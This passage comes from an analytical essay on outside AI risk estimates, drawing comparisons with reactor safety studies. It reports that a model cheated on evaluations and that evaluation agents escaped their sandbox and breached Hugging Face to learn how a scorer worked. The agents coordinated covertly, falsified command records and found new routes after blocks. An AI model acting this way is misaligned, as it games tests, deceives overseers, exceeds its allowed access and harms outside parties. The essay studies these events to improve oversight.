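where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

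In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI. OpenAI had given it access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw written reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, but the result depended heavily on that choice:

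| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. An invented model shows how this happens. Suppose it attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
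|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 80%, 50% and 20%, and the horizon is 8 hours. If it counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80% and 70%. The model then passes most tasks of every length, so the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task, at about 180 hours. Discarding the cheating gives about 21 hours, but it removes half of the longest tasks, where the evidence matters most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because leaving out the cheating meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

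Counting cheating as failure measures how much useful work the model does within the rules. But it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, since finding a loophole may be much easier than doing the work. When judging danger, understating ability is the worse error, because it could make a capable model look safe.

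R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even this wide range excludes 11.3 hours, the result under METR's usual scoring rule. The interval reflects how much the estimate might vary with a different sample of tasks, but not with a different scoring rule. The Reactor Safety Study's error band had the same limitation. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

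METR's evaluation went further than a review, because METR used its own tasks and scoring rules to independently measure one input to a risk judgment, the model's ability to do software work. METR did not convert the time horizon into a probability of harm.

### Faults in a coding test

Faulty tasks can also make a benchmark misleading. SWE-bench Pro consists of coding problems from real software projects. OpenAI recommended it to other developers in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, after finding that an older test partly measured whether models had seen the answers during training. In July 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks were misleading or too vague, and others had tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions.

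Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 30 of them reject every correct answer. A model that solves all the sound tasks scores only 70%. A developer with a danger threshold of 80% would conclude that the model was below it, even though no model could reach 80% without cheating. OpenAI says it uses capability measurements in its safety decisions, so faults like these can affect those decisions as well as model rankings.

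Broken tasks can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 70 are sound. A model that solves 60 sound tasks and no broken ones scores 60%. A weaker model might solve 50 sound tasks and pass 15 broken ones because it has seen the expected solutions, and score 65%. This is a realistic concern. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the problems.

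OpenAI did not create SWE-bench Pro, so its audit is an outside review, but the benchmark ranks OpenAI's own models. Someone else had also audited the whole set and reported, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact names that the original programmers had used. This figure is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because a task can be broken without being impossible. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

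## Whether AI risk estimates should be derived again by outsiders

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports and made its own measurements of models, but it has not calculated the chance of a catastrophe. Developers have a stake in the answer, which is one reason to want outsiders to calculate it. A company that rates a model's risk as very low can release it and earn money, while a higher rating means delay or expensive safeguards.

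Bias of this kind need not involve dishonesty, and a reviewer can easily miss it. Suppose an estimate is the product of ten judgments, and the developer's staff set each one 20% too low. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing unreasonable, since nobody knows any of these quantities to within 20%. But the product would be 0.8¹⁰, or about a ninth, of the correct value. Outsiders who made all ten judgments themselves would have less reason to set them low, so the two estimates would probably differ.

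A reviewer also starts from the developer's own list of dangers. A reviewer given Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe will probably spend most of the available time on those eight. A good reviewer can look beyond the framework, as METR did when it noticed a gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research. But people who draw their own event tree have to ask what belongs on it.

### The breach at Hugging Face

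In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact each other. According to OpenAI, some got onto the internet through an internal system that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day.

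Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be broken into by the permitted route, and agents assigned those programs looked for ways to cheat.

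An outside assessment had anticipated part of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially within months. The July agents loosely fit the definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched them itself, but the staff in charge did not know they were working together on the internet.

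METR's warning gave no probability, and it did not prepare even METR's own staff for the details. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began, even though she already knew a breach had happened: the number of agents, how much they communicated, what they were trying to get from Hugging Face, how readily they sacrificed their own tasks to help others, and how hard they worked to falsify their records. An outside team estimating the risk in June might well have omitted this kind of accident from its tree too.

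Outsiders might have more easily found a gap in OpenAI's own assessments. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now also apply its safety benchmarks to unreleased models, which implies that it had not routinely done so. A reviewer who checked only the assessments of released models would have missed the research model.

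OpenAI also had warnings. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and on 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, some people had seen the problem before the accident but others did not act on the warning, and a better risk estimate would not have fixed that.

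### What the outside investigators could and could not settle

The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An engineer who accepted the earlier explanation would have protected the answers better, which would have done little to remove the agents' motive.

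OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone estimating future risk needs these answers because they help show how often such events happen, how bad they can get and what would prevent them. The investigators also did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in that attack gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

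The investigators also benefited from extra time. They were originally going to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Cotra writes that they discovered the efforts to falsify records on the second-to-last day. A two-day investigation would probably have missed these efforts. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another.

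The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to delegate most of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and acknowledged they could not rule out that it had misled them. This is a possible common cause failure, since a tendency that led the model to help other agents cheat might also lead it to describe the cheating too favorably. The investigators noticed it adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They caught several errors by checking samples by hand and expected that others remained.

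OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. Even so, the outsiders gave readers more to check than the company did. According to the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, while METR's quotes it.

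### Objections to a fresh estimate

Developers and outsiders have no agreed accident model for AI to recompute, whereas reactor analysts can at least start from the same engineering drawings. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told state legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. An estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to standardize than an audit. But reactor analysts had no agreed model in 1972 either, and Rasmussen's team had to build one. METR's assessment of means, motive and opportunity also shows that outsiders can devise a framework without borrowing a developer's. Its conclusion was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence that anyone could use such a framework to produce defensible numbers.

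Data on AI catastrophes are thinner than the records Rasmussen's team had for reactors. This weakens the developer's own estimate as much as an outsider's, and both need wide bounds. Incidents can improve the estimates, as precursors did for reactors, if analysts count them properly. Suppose a company runs 50 large evaluations and one ends like the July breach. Because the 700 attacking agents shared their discoveries, the breach is better counted as one event in 50 evaluations, which gives a 90% interval from about one in 1,000 to one in ten. Counting each agent as a separate event would give a rate that looks accurate to within about 6%. Independent investigations of more incidents, which METR has urged, would slowly narrow the interval.

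A number may also give false precision, as one in 20,000 did in the Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary. In an example from AI, Cotra wrote in her article that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". After readers asked how a takeover would happen, she added an explanation of the steps she had in mind. This gave people something to dispute, which the percentage alone had not. Outsiders who re-derive an estimate should therefore publish the steps and bounds first, and could leave out a single total.

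Speed is a more serious obstacle. Rasmussen's team took three years, and an AI developer would replace its model several times in that period. Smaller exercises can be much faster. Wijk and colleagues agreed their terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August. METR also designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess whole companies instead of single models and to be repeated at intervals, so that much of the framework can be reused. This only partly solves the problem, because the assessment period ended on 16 March, almost four months before the breach, and an old framework may not cover something a new model can do.

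Some details would be dangerous to publish, especially in an estimate of the risk from biological weapons. Outsiders can read such material without publishing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, lets developers make auditors work on the developers' premises and restrict their note-taking, but requires developers to show auditors unredacted versions of what the developers publish. A government institute could work under similar rules. But the public would have to trust the outsiders as well as the developer, because nobody else could reproduce the calculation.

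Few people are both competent to do the work and free of ties to the companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers. It let each company withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. One reader replied that the evaluator has more need of the relationship than the company has of being evaluated.

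A partial remedy is to choose people with opposing ties, as the NRC did when it put both critics and defenders of the study on the Lewis Committee. Specialists from other fields could also do parts of the work. Estimating how many criminals would use a new tool, for example, requires more knowledge of crime than of AI. A government or a shared industry fund could pay these outsiders, so that no developer could end their income by refusing the next contract.

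### Failures that adapt

A person trying to misuse an AI model looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm, whereas a pump fails without regard to the consequences. Suppose a model's safeguards have three weak points, where attempts succeed 8%, 9% and 10% of the time. If attempts were spread evenly, as random faults might be, the average success rate would be 9%, and closing the third weak point would cut it by more than a third, to 5.7%. But an attacker who has tested all three uses the third and moves to the second when the third is closed, so the success rate falls only from 10% to 9%. An analyst using the reactor method would greatly exaggerate the benefit of the repair.

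WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 both left out sabotage. Reactor studies are therefore least useful for estimating the risk of misuse, which is a large part of the risk from AI.

The July breach shows that AI agents can adapt too. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the system that supplied their software, and over two days it blocked the routes they had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages through the same system. They then used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Blocking a route removes a branch from a fault tree, but here it led the agents to search for another route, and one agent's discovery became available to hundreds.

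An AI model's failure rate depends heavily on its setting. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Rasmussen's team also had to adjust pump failure rates for hot steam. But when software and instructions can change a model's failure rate a hundredfold, a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, so any estimate has to specify how people will use the model.

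For these reasons, outsiders should not expect to produce a stable estimate for AI comparable to the reactor figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The lessons that still apply to AI are those that did not depend on component records: safeguards can share a weakness, a narrow uncertainty band does not show that the tree is complete, and advisers who already agree will give too narrow a range.

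### What laws and pledges require

By early October 2026, several laws and voluntary commitments called for some kind of outside check on AI developers.

| Measure | Status | Audit of procedures | Testing of models | Fresh risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Required every year | Developers must have a policy on using outside assessors | Not required |
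| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary for developers | Optional | Possible | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registers auditors | Sets standards for auditors | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Law | Regulators can check compliance | Regulators can test models | Possible, not required |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible | Possible | Not promised |
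| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September | Promised | Not specified | Not promised |

Illinois goes furthest among the American states. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. Each company must write a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement unique among state laws.

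An auditor under this law could find that a developer had fully followed its framework, even though the framework left out an important danger. The law reduces this problem by requiring the framework to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The assessment would therefore include an unreleased research model like OpenAI's. But the developer still chooses the method and sets the thresholds, and nobody else has to calculate the risk.

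California's governor signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 requires the state to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks and to set the rules for designation by January 2028, but developers don't have to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It defines a covered audit as an examination of internal controls, processes or systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to MLex (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex, expects more audit requirements to follow.

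Similar ideas are at an earlier stage elsewhere. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license such organizations and large developers would hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use this power when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The evaluation could include a new risk estimate, but the Act doesn't require one.

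The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block dangerous models, much as American aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In September he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see warnings like those of May and June as they appear, instead of reconstructing them afterwards. They would be well placed to make their own risk estimate, but neither pledge, as news outlets reported it, includes one.

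The White House accord has no legal force. Six technology companies signed it with President Trump, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

### Smaller ways to re-derive an estimate

Outsiders can learn more than an audit would show without recalculating everything. The simplest step is for developers to publish their inputs and assumptions so that others can change them. The Lewis Committee asked for this when it complained that the Reactor Safety Study was hard to scrutinize, and SaferAI has published the inputs to its cyberattack models. In the invented example of a one-in-2,000 chance of harm from misuse, a reader who thinks misuse is five times as likely can see that the answer becomes one in 400. But readers who change only the numbers are still using the developer's tree, so they will not find a missing branch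 unless the developer publishes the tree too and someone looks for one.

Another option is to re-derive only the step that matters most. The committee's advice to carry bounds through the whole calculation is a way to find it. The invented plant's melt frequency was the product of three numbers with error factors of 3, 3 and 10. The share of the total uncertainty that comes from the third, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

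(ln 10)² ÷ [(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 69%

If outsiders reduced the third error factor from 10 to 3, the error factor of the product would fall from 16 to about 7. Removing all uncertainty from one of the other two factors would reduce the product's error factor only to 13. In Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the obvious candidate for outside review is the claim about covert capabilities, on which several other claims depend. Outsiders could design their own tests of how well a model can hide what it is doing.

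METR's measurements of what models can do are the nearest example in AI of outsiders re-deriving one step of a risk estimate. The evidence that this can change an estimate comes only from reactors, where the American Physical Society's group re-derived the estimate of long-term harm, and Hsieh and Okrent re-derived the estimate for earthquakes. Neither had the resources of Rasmussen's team.

A sponsor could also commission two estimates from teams that do not consult each other, modeled on NUREG-1150's use of both Livermore's and EPRI's earthquake hazard curves. For an AI system, a government institute and the developer could each produce an estimate. This design, too, draws only on the nuclear record, and none of the laws or pledges in the table includes it.

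Two estimates also provide a test of their error bands. If both teams give an error factor of 5, and their bands are honest and their errors independent, then in 90% of cases their medians should differ by less than

exp(√2 × ln 5) ≈ 10

times. A hundredfold gap should happen only about once in 1,100 cases, so it would be strong evidence that at least one band was too narrow, even if nobody could say which median was closer to the truth. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the teams may have made the same mistake. They should therefore avoid sharing experts or using the same AI model for their analysis, and each should draw its tree before seeing the other's.
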